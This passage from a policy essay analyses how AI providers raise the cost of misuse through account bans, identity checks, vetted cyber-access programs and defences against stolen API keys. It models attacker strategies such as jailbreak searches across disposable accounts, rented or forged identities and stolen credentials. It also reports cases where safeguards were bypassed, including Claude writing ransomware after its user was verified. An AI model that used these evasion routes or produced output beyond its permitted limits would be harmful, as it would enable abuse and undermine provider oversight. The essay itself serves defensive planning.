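Companies can also act directly against the suppliers of accounts. In December 2023, Microsoft obtained a court order against a group based in Vietnam that it calls Storm-1152. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*, the group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and sold tools for passing CAPTCHAs on other companies' sites. Its customers included several ransomware and extortion groups. Microsoft observed that criminals need more accounts when companies shut down fraudulent ones quickly, and that buying accounts is easier than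 opening thousands themselves.

Storm-1152's accounts must have been very cheap. Microsoft estimates that the group made millions of dollars in revenue. If it had made $7.5 million and sold every account, the average price would have been one cent.

Immediately after Microsoft seized the group's websites, total sign-up traffic, including honest sign-ups, fell by about 60%, according to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*. Microsoft had been classifying 60% or more of sign-ups as abusive, so the drop suggests that most fraudulent registration stopped for a time. A lawyer for the company says the group's activity fell almost to zero "for quite some time".

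Storm-1152 later returned with a new site, RockCAPTCHA, aimed at the puzzles that protect Microsoft's sign-up page. Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024, a little over seven months after the first seizure, and took over the new site too. Microsoft has not published how far sign-ups recovered in between, or what happened to the price of an account. The 60% figure covers only Microsoft's own services, so it doesn't show how many of the group's customers bought accounts elsewhere.

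The case also shows how cheap accounts hurt other businesses. In March 2023, fake Outlook and Hotmail accounts were using up the free trials of one of Microsoft's large customers and causing outages. The customer responded by blocking all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, including those of honest people. An AI company that offers free trials could face the same choice.

### What bans add to a search

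Suppose a jailbreak search takes 10,000 queries at four cents each, or $400 in tokens. If the provider bans each account after 20 queries, the search uses up 500 accounts. These add $50 to the bill if accounts cost ten cents each, and $15,000 if they cost $30 each. The table shows the added cost for three account lifetimes. Its middle columns use the average American and Japanese verification prices from the Cambridge index.

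| Queries before a ban | $0.10 | $0.26 | $4.93 | $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 | $130 | $2,465 | $15,000 |
| 200 | $5 | $13 | $247 | $1,500 |
| 2,000 | $0.50 | $1.30 | $25 | $150 |

Banning accounts after just 20 queries makes the search seven times as expensive at the Japanese price, but only a third more expensive at the American price. A provider that relies on phone checks in countries where accounts are cheap should therefore raise the price of an account before it works on faster bans.

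Free credit can cancel or reverse the effect. Twenty queries at four cents each use 80 cents' worth of tokens, which a dollar of credit on each new account would cover. An attacker with ten-cent accounts would then pay $50 for the whole search instead of $400 in tokens, and would get another dollar of credit by replacing each banned account.

Prepaid credit works like a deposit if the provider keeps it after a ban. If each account requires $20 of credit and has $19.20 left when it is banned, the attacker loses $9,600 over 500 accounts.

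### How the example could fail

The example depends on the provider recognizing an attacker within 20 queries, which requires a good filter. If the filter flags half the attempts, the provider can wait for the tenth flag and still ban the account after about 20. If it flags only 5%, the provider has to ban the account at the first flag. An ordinary customer with 0.1% of requests flagged would then have a 63% chance of being banned within 1,000 requests. Waiting for the third flag would reduce that risk to 8%, but the attacker could make about 60 attempts per account, and the $15,000 would fall to about $5,000.

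Attackers can also search for jailbreaks where nobody bans them, for example on a model they have downloaded. If they make 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts there, the remaining 1,000 use up 50 accounts, which cost $1,500 at $30 each. This helps them only if the jailbreaks they find also work on the target. None of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI's red-teamer found for Grok 4.5 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so practicing on a weak model would not have given that attacker a ready-made universal jailbreak for the strongest ones. It might still have taught the attacker which ideas to develop.

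Sharing weakens the example most, because someone who spends $15,400 on a search, including $15,000 for accounts, could recover it by selling the jailbreak to 100 people for $154 each. If the filters don't recognize the jailbreak, each buyer may need only one account, so the cost of bans during the search falls on the finder. A provider can make this trade less attractive by patching quickly, because people will pay less for a jailbreak that may stop working within days.

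Attackers who never send an obviously harmful request are harder to ban. They can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which tests defenses that track a user across sessions, acknowledges that switching accounts could defeat such tracking, but argues that switching still costs the attacker money because each account needs its own sign-up and perhaps another payment method. Opening and switching accounts may also create unusual patterns that the provider can detect.

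### How fast to ban

How long an abusive account lasts depends on how quickly the provider bans it, and human review can slow bans down. In a report to the European Union covering most of 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each ChatGPT account's violations, sends warnings, and may close the account after repeated misuse. But human reviewers typically identified the violations that could lead to closure.

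If a program sends one query per second and a reviewer takes an hour to respond after an account's twentieth query, the account can send 3,600 more in that time. The 10,000-query search would then take three accounts, which cost $90 at $30 each.

A temporary suspension avoids this delay. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its protections are sufficient, describes a developer that temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. While the account is inactive, a person can decide whether to ban the user permanently. An honest customer loses access during the review, which may take an hour or several days depending on how many reviewers the provider employs.

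Like an immediate surcharge, a fast suspension shows the attacker which wording to avoid. A provider could hide which wording triggered the suspension by closing accounts in batches at irregular times, but each account would then last longer. This delay hurts the provider most when accounts cost $30, because the attacker gets queries they would otherwise have to pay for.

### Linked accounts

Sharing resources saves attackers money, but it also leaves evidence that the provider can use. Suppose a $5 SIM card supports ten accounts. The 500 accounts in the example then need 50 cards, for $250. If the provider adds up the flags from all accounts on one number and closes those accounts together after 20 queries, each card is good for only 20 queries in total. The attacker then needs 500 cards and pays $2,500, the same as buying a separate card for each account.

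Maleki and colleagues make the same point, but caution that accounts that share a resource don't always belong to one person. A family may use one phone number, and a phone company may give an old number to a new customer. A provider could respond to a shared number by reviewing the accounts together, and close them all only if their requests are also similar.

In the Google research, sellers of fake accounts typically had access to a phone number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. A provider could therefore send a second code a few days after sign-up, or before it raises an account's limits. A buyer would then have to rent the number for longer or lose the account. Some honest customers, such as travelers who have changed their SIM card, would also fail this check and would need another way to confirm the account.

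### Wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of its decisions it reverses. The following table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July, with the editions of January 2026 and August 2025 and an earlier report, *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
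| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. Reversals may have risen faster than bans because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to correct. The figures don't separate jailbreaking from other grounds for a ban, which, according to Anthropic, include opening an account from an unsupported country. They also don't show how many requests an account made before it was banned, which is the number a provider most needs to estimate what bans cost an attacker.

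The share of wrongful bans is also uncertain. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably too high, because an honest customer has much more reason to appeal than someone who has lost a ten-cent account. But some honest people give up without appealing, and a reviewer may uphold a mistaken ban.

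A single fault can also lock out many honest customers. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. The company restored access the same day, then had to sort out the affected subscriptions and credits, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of its status notices. Appeals don't always catch such errors. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had deactivated some accounts by mistake and told those still locked out to open a support ticket.

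OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account when it suspects that someone else has broken into it, so the victim of a break-in can lose access. It may also deactivate accounts whose owners don't complete a required identity or age check, which can affect people who missed the email.

A ban usually harms an honest customer more than an attacker. An attacker with a stock of ten-cent accounts switches to the next one, while an honest customer may lose months of conversations, unfinished work and a product that depends on the model. Anthropic reduces part of this loss by letting people log in to export their data after it bans their consumer accounts for breaking its usage policy.

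Stricter sign-up checks make a wrongful ban harder to recover from. If a provider blocks the phone number and payment card along with the account, an attacker buys another of each, but most honest people have only one number and can't start again. A provider that makes accounts harder to replace also needs a fast appeals process with human review, and should unblock the number and card whenever it reverses a ban.

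## Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer (KYC) check makes a banned account harder to replace. An attacker can buy another phone number or payment card but has only one legal identity, so the provider can refuse anyone it has banned before. The check also exposes the attacker to punishment, because the provider can give the police a name.

### The expected penalty

For an attacker who weighs costs, using up one account now costs

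A + r·S,

where A is the replacement cost, r is the chance that the misuse leads to punishment, and S is what the attacker would pay to avoid that punishment. Suppose the provider detects half of all misuse, the identity on file is genuine in 20% of those cases, and the courts punish 10% of the attackers whom the provider can name. Then r is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. If S is $100,000, each account carries an expected penalty of $1,000, far more than the $30 that an account cost in earlier examples. At 500 requests per account, the account cost per request would rise from 6 cents to $2.06.

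Because r is a product, the penalty disappears if any factor is zero. If the filters don't recognize a jailbreak, the provider has nothing to report. If the attacker used another person's identity, the police get the wrong name. An attacker in a country that neither prosecutes nor extradites can show a genuine passport and risk only the account. In each case only A remains, and a state-backed group can usually afford it. Many jailbreak attempts also break the provider's terms but no criminal law, so the police may have no case even against someone they can find.

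The penalty matters most for low-volume misuse, where the price of one account hardly affects the attacker's budget. It does little more to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or go to prison for it. But the police can still use a name to stop that person beforehand, which is why Redwood Research's plan combined passport checks with reports to the FBI.

### The price of another identity

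An attacker can pay someone to pass the check, use a stolen identity, register a shell company, or present a forged document and video. The cost of each method for AI accounts is uncertain, so the following figures are illustrative.

The number of accounts a provider allows per identity matters as much as the difficulty of the check. Suppose an attacker can pay people $50 each to verify an account with their ID and a selfie. The 10,000-query search described earlier, with a ban after every 20 queries, would take 500 people and $25,000, plus the time to recruit them. If the provider let each person verify ten accounts, the attacker would need only 50 people and $2,500.

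Unlike paying people, forgery has a mostly upfront cost, so the cost per account falls as the attacker opens more accounts. If a setup that can produce convincing documents and video costs $5,000, each account costs $100 when the attacker opens 50 and $10 when the attacker opens 500. Above 100 accounts, forging is cheaper than paying people. Forgery therefore suits high-volume misuse better, as long as the provider doesn't learn to recognize the forgeries and close all the accounts together.

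Setting up a shell company takes a registration fee and some paperwork, and one approval may cover many users. If the company cost $500 to set up and obtained access for 50 users, the cost would be $10 per user, although a single ban could remove them all.

An attacker who rents an identity also shifts the risk of punishment to its owner, who may not understand what they have agreed to. Prosecuting owners who rent out their identities could raise the rental price, but it would punish people who are often poorer and easier to find than the attacker.

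### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations using its API. heise online's *AI access only with verification* reports that the company wanted to curb unsafe use after a small number of developers broke its terms. A representative had to show a government ID to unlock upcoming models and some additional features, while models already available were unaffected. Each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

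Under that rule, one person could verify about four organizations a year, so 125 people could have supplied 500 accounts within a year. By October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allowed each person to verify only one account or organization and warned that further attempts could lead to blocked access. An attacker would now need 500 people to supply the same number of accounts. The stricter rule may also inconvenience an honest developer who has verified a personal account and later needs to verify an employer's.

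Some customers must also verify their business. OpenAI asks for a legal name and address, may request a tax or registration number, and may compare the answers with official records. But verifying an organization doesn't identify everyone who uses its account, a criticism made by an analyst quoted in IT Brew (2025) when the checks began. A company with a thousand employees, or one whose chatbot serves a million people, can pass with one representative's ID, and resellers can pass the check on behalf of others.

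Anthropic started asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). A privacy policy that took effect in July covers the checks on Free, Pro and Max accounts. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesperson said the policy applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

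Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes more occasions for a check, including access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and safety or compliance measures. It names no exempt groups, but the checks are selective, so most consumers can use Claude without showing an ID.

An identity check that comes only after an account is flagged does little to raise the cost of replacing that account. The attacker can abandon it and open another, which may cost ten cents. Honest customers have a reason to complete the check, so it is useful for sorting out false alarms. To keep banned people out, the provider would have to check identities before granting the access that attackers want.

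### Access programs for security work

In cybersecurity, both companies have made some access depend on who the customer is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the reason with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the software or someone who wants to break into it. A filter cannot always tell from the words alone which one is asking.

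Suppose one in 1,000 people who make such requests is an attacker, and a vetting process approves 95% of honest applicants and 5% of attackers. If everyone applied, about one in 19,000 approved users would be an attacker. If attackers were ten times as likely to apply as honest users, because the relaxed safeguards are worth more to them, the figure would be about one in 1,900. Vetting would still help, but much less than one would expect from its error rates.

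OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak, with tiers named Blue and Red. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. The table below compares both programs with the more general identity checks, based on the companies' help pages from the second half of 2026.

| Check or program | Who can go through it | What it unlocks | What remains |
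|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI verification | Individuals and organizations | Certain models, features and programs | Usual safeguards |
| Claude ID check | Selected users | Certain capabilities, or an appeal after a flag | Usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Usual safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra; some blocks on other models |
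| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Some blocks; no automatic exemption from data retention |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Data retention and review of flags by default |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Same as Defense Access |
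| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure | Same as Defense Access |

OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules for individuals. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher generally can't get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an approved individual can use Claude Mythos 5.2, but only for defensive tasks.

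Neither company removes all its safeguards for approved customers. In all three of its tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious aim. It also leaves its biology safeguards unchanged for verified security researchers. By default, both companies let approved customers use their access only for internal work. Anthropic can separately approve services that a customer's own staff run for clients, but it does not yet accept products that would let those clients prompt the model.

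Monitoring matters more once a customer faces fewer refusals, because an abuser who passes the vetting will get more from each request. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, unless their organization already has an exemption, and by default people review the automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so only exempt organizations can join the program there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI may also limit the use of its more permissive models without data retention, particularly through outside platforms where it knows less about the user. Without monitoring, a provider would be unlikely to detect misuse, so the expected penalty would fall towards zero even if every identity were genuine.

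Someone who steals a verified account gets its relaxed safeguards. OpenAI therefore requires individuals in Daybreak to log in with a physical security key, and withdraws approval if they remove it. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys.

### How strict the vetting is

Anthropic asks for much more evidence at the higher tiers. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government ID, a description of their security work, and possibly a selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognized accreditation must have been in business for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, two testers with security certifications, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.

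Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on a company and a website and pays two certified testers $5,000 each to lend their names. The application costs $11,000 and takes a year to prepare. If Anthropic bans the firm after 500 requests, each request has cost $22, and the attacker has to wait another year unless a second firm is ready. This would prevent most high-volume misuse, but a state-backed group could register several firms in advance or use a genuine company that it controls.

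Anthropic also asks organizations to attest to security measures such as background checks on staff. A dishonest firm could lie, so independent evidence is more useful. Anthropic prefers public registries and certification directories, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusing real organizations. The company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access to them, and it is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. These checks address the risk that a real company with accurate papers will pass its access on, which an ID cannot prevent.

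An account from April 2026, when the program had a single level, suggests that its controls were weak. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being approved a few days after applying. Helton understood that writing ransomware was still forbidden, but Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote it. Helton judged that the verification "wasn't exactly robust".

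The approval was not necessarily a mistake, because Helton describes work that the program was meant to support. The ransomware is stronger evidence of a problem, because it shows that the model did not reliably stay within the program's limits after approval. This was one person's test of one model, and Anthropic has since redesigned the program. In an email that a customer posted in September, Anthropic (2026) said it would continue to block ransomware development regardless of a user's verification status.

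Another applicant, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), got approval within three hours and guessed that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization. If so, the process favored established professionals over beginners and gave attackers a reason to impersonate someone with a public record.

OpenAI's verification of individuals for Daybreak Blue also had a technical problem. After finding it, the company removed access from the affected accounts and told people to apply again. It apologized but did not promise to restore their access.

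### The order to exclude foreign nationals

In June 2026, the US government tried to restrict access to an AI model by nationality. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

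Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same things.

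On June 26, the government relaxed the order to let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. The company resolved the dispute by changing its safeguards, without having to establish anyone's nationality.

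Anthropic's present identity checks would not have been enough to comply with the order. A passport states nationality, but a driver's license, which Anthropic also accepts, usually does not. A verified company may also employ people from many countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that such an order can also cover indirect use, for example when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that sends requests to the model. A provider would need its business customers to check their staff's nationality and block anyone the order covers in every connected program.

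Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. The order would have excluded foreign security teams while leaving access open to American attackers and to foreign attackers using an American's identity. A government might want such a rule to keep a capability from a rival state, which is a different aim from deterring individual abusers.

Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Both cases depended on decisions about particular models rather than a general rule about identifying customers.

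Banks, by contrast, are legally required to verify their customers' identities, learn what normal activity looks like for each customer, and examine high-risk customers more closely. Model providers appear to have no comparable general duty in the United States or the European Union. In 2024, the US government proposed know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power, which is a different service from providing models. Helton suspects that AI companies may have adopted voluntary checks partly to protect themselves if a victim sues them over an AI-assisted attack.

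### Identity checks in other industries

An identity check can reduce abuse in one place without reducing it overall, as rules for domain names show. In December 2009, at the same time as the price increase described earlier, China introduced stricter paperwork for .cn domains. Applicants had to submit documents, including a business license, and spammers moved to other domain endings, notably Russia's .ru.

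Suppose an identity rule cuts the number of spam domains under one ending from 10,000 to 1,000, while 8,000 more appear under other endings. The registry can truthfully report a 90% fall, but the total has fallen by only 10%. Measuring the effect on abuse requires counting spam domains under all endings and comparing the trend with what would have happened without the rule.

Denmark's registry introduced stricter identity checks for .dk domains in 2017. Danish applicants confirm their identity electronically, and the registry may ask higher-risk foreign applicants for documents. The registry later reported that the share of .dk web shops suspected of selling counterfeits or otherwise infringing intellectual property had fallen from more than 6% to well under 1%. The drop is large enough that the checks probably drove many of these shops off .dk. But the before-and-after comparison doesn't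 measure how many reopened under .com, where Danish shoppers could still find them.

Under European payment rules, banks must usually confirm an electronic payment with two separate proofs, such as a password and the customer's phone. In a 2024 report, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Payments abroad are riskier for other reasons too, so the rule can't explain the whole difference. The comparison with AI is also limited, because two-step confirmation protects customers from impersonators, while an AI provider needs to stop a customer who may be acting under their own name.

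Evidence on SIM registration is weaker. Mexico required mobile users to register in 2009 and repealed the law three years later, after it failed to help combat the crimes it targeted. The Cambridge index can't separate the effect of such rules from that of expensive SIM cards. An attacker can also often avoid a national rule by using another country's numbers.

Being forced to switch providers may hinder an AI abuser more than a spammer. A .ru link works about as well for a spammer as a .cn link, while someone who needs the strongest model for a difficult task may have no equal substitute. But an older model is good enough for writing phishing messages. KYC checks on a leading model are therefore more likely to reduce misuse that depends on its special abilities than misuse that any competent model can support.

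### Costs to honest customers

An identity check requires people to trust a company with documents that are hard to replace and an image of their face, which they can't replace. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and hold the IDs and selfies. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems or use the verification data to train models, though it can view the images when needed. Critics have objected to Persona's data retention policies and to investor Peter Thiel's stake in both companies, according to SC Media.

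Keeping the documents with a specialist may be safer than having every AI company store them itself, but it also puts more of them in one place. Geudens argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that mandatory checks create targets for identity thieves. The article cites a November 2026 breach in which an attacker obtained data on about 1.2 million people from 82 Flemish municipalities through a company that served their recycling centers. That was not a KYC system, so the case shows the danger of collecting personal data centrally but doesn't show how often identity checkers are breached.

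A leak would also help attackers, because stolen documents make it easier to pass the next company's check. A provider could reduce this risk by storing only the result of the check. But to recognize a banned person, it must keep something to compare, such as an encoded form of the document number, and to help the police, it must keep the name.

Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that a provider won't accept. OpenAI and Anthropic require a physical, unexpired ID and reject digital versions. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. A refugee, a homeless person or someone waiting for a new passport could fail the check without having done anything wrong.

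People with the right documents can also fail verification. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer complained that Persona had accepted their ID but OpenAI still refused access, with no explanation or chance to try again. OpenAI now says that staff cannot manually override a verification result, although some customers may get a retry or an appeal. Customers who are turned down keep the access they already had, so a wrongful rejection does less harm than a ban would.

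Anonymity has legitimate uses too. A journalist may want to analyze a leaked document, an employee may want advice about reporting an employer, and a patient may want to ask about a stigmatized illness. If the provider links their names to their conversations, a court order, a breach or a curious member of its staff could reveal both, even if the provider has promised to use identity data only for verification. Some people will stop asking, and the provider will have no record of the questions they withheld.

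### Checking fewer people

Limiting the check to high-risk uses spares most customers these problems. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 2% of them need advanced cyber or biology help, and the check wrongly rejects 1% of honest people. Checking everyone would turn away about 10,000 people, compared with 200 if the provider checked only those who need that help. The limited check would also leave the provider with 20,000 identity records to protect instead of a million.

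The ordinary service still needs strong safeguards, because an attacker with a universal jailbreak that works there can get dangerous help without applying for anything. But the provider can make the ordinary filters stricter when professionals have another way to get the help they need. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. A verified security team with access to a more permissive model loses less from such a policy than a customer without an alternative.

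### Proving personhood without a name

An AI provider can get some of the benefits of KYC without learning a customer's name. In a proof-of-personhood system, an issuer, such as a government office, checks each person once and gives them a digital credential. The person's device can then prove to the provider that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The system also uses cryptography to produce a code that is always the same for that person at that provider but different at every other company. If the provider bans the code, the person can't open a second account. The provider still never learns who they are and can't combine its records with another company's.

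Such a credential raises the replacement cost without adding an expected penalty. If an attacker had to pay $50 to rent each credential, 500 accounts would cost $25,000, the same as with rented IDs. The credential could protect nearly as well as a KYC check against high-volume misuse, but it would be weaker against low-volume misuse, because someone who needs one account could use their own credential without fearing that the provider would give the police their name. A system could let the issuer reveal the name under a court order, but users would then have to trust the issuer and the courts, and the system would have to keep a link between the code and the person.

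Errors are also harder to correct when nobody knows the person's name. If a thief uses a stolen credential and the provider bans its code, the owner has to prove that someone else made the requests. The issuer could replace the credential with one that has a new code, but then banned abusers would falsely report theirs stolen to get new codes too. If the replacement kept the old code, the owner would remain banned until the provider accepted an appeal.

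## Stolen keys and resold access

Prices and identity checks raise an attacker's costs only if the attacker is the provider's customer. Someone who steals another customer's API key pays nothing per request, because the victim is billed, and the cost of replacing the key is the price of another stolen one. The expected penalty also falls, because the provider's records show the victim's name, so any investigation starts with the wrong person. Someone who buys from an unofficial reseller pays a discounted price for an account that has already passed the provider's checks.

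### What thieves take

Security researchers call the theft of AI access LLMjacking, a term the cloud security company Sysdig introduced in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people in sanctioned countries or people whom an AI service had banned. A banned attacker can therefore use a stolen key instead of opening a new account.

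Thieves steal cloud credentials and session tokens as well as API keys. A cloud credential lets its holder manage a company's rented computers and sometimes switch on AI models there. A session token keeps a person logged in, so a thief who copies it needs neither the password nor the second proof of identity. In November 2026, Google and its incident response business Mandiant described a year of such cases in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Thieves most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Even a company that doesn't use AI can get a large AI bill. Several victims had never activated the AI services that the thieves used, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026).

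*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes one collection of data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Okta, which sells identity software and employs Kirk, examined the collection and found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. One collection can't show what share of all keys leak, but it suggests that session tokens are much easier to find than working API keys.

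Attackers also search constantly for AI systems that their owners have left open to the internet. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, between December 2025 and January 2026, though the count doesn't show how soon after a leak the first thief arrives. In one of Google's cases, thieves who had gained access made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. Anthropic's entry-level limit of 4,000 requests a minute would not have slowed them.

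### What victims are billed

The following charges come from Sysdig, Okta and Google. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported the first figure from Sysdig's early research.

| Case | Charges | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, May 2024 | $46,000 a day | Projection |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Projection |
| One victim in Sysdig's research | $30,000 in three hours | Actual |
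| A software architect, April 2026 | $25,000 | Actual |
| Google's cases, 2026 | Over $100,000 in one day | Actual |
| Google's largest cases, 2026 | Up to $1 million in total | Actual |

These companies sell security products or investigate serious incidents, so their figures are probably a poor guide to the average theft. They do show how much an attacker can spend before anyone intervenes. A jailbreak search against the best-defended models costs at least $14,200 in tokens, which a thief using $100,000 worth a day would get through in about three and a half hours. The token bill would no longer deter the thief, though the search would still take skill and the provider could notice the flagged requests.

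### Why a high price attracts thieves

A high official price makes stolen access more valuable. Suppose a stolen credential gives access to U tokens before someone shuts it off. If the official price is P per token and the thief resells at a discount of d, the revenue is

U × P × (1 − d).

The cost of stealing a credential does not depend on the provider's price. If a thief spends $200 to steal a credential that provides $5,000 worth of usage, reselling that usage at 90% off brings in $500, a profit of $300. If the provider doubles its price and the thief sells the same amount of usage at the same discount, revenue rises to $1,000 and profit to $800.

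The buyer also avoids most of any price increase. In the earlier phishing example, the provider had to raise the cost of a message from 0.22 cents to 5 cents to remove the profit. A phisher who bought stolen access at 90% off would pay half a cent and keep 4.5 cents per message. Forfeited deposits and surcharges on flagged requests have the same weakness, because the victim of the theft pays them.

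Techzine reports discounts of 40 to 60% below retail for one large campaign, and Kirk reports 70 to 90% off subscriptions. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst, mentions discounts of up to 97%, which would bring a $200 monthly subscription down to $6. Some sellers also promise to replace banned accounts for free. The seller has to pay for the new account and will try to recover the money from all customers, so buyers who are rarely banned subsidize those who are banned often.

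*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that the average underground price of an AI account more than doubled in 2026. Mitchell attributes the trade to the high cost of advanced models and computing power. The average price alone doesn't show whether prices rose because of demand, which would lead to more theft, or because accounts became harder to steal, which would mean that the defenses are working.

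### The Storm-2139 case

The best-documented case of stolen access used for harmful output involves Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft noticed the abuse in July 2024 and traced it to API keys stolen from paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. Microsoft calls the group behind the abuse Storm-2139. In December 2024, it sued ten unnamed people and asked a Virginia court to let it seize their infrastructure.

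Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) names four people, who appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. It alleges that they supplied software and stolen credentials, which users combined with methods of bypassing the safeguards to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

Applicants for the service had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria and give an accurate name and address, but the thieves used the keys of customers who had already done so. Saving money was probably not the main benefit for users who wanted harmful images, since 5,000 images at an illustrative ten cents each would have cost $500. A stolen key also meant that any ban or investigation would first affect the key's owner.

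Three of the seven end users in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may have wanted only free access, so even a perfect safeguard against harmful images would not have removed all the demand for stolen keys.

The suppliers could be traced. Microsoft also located one person in Illinois and another in Austria. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the time being, to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case. The suppliers' expected penalty was therefore above zero. But naming them took Microsoft seven months and a lawsuit, and it is unlikely to do the same for someone who buys a few hundred answers.

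### Where resellers get their access

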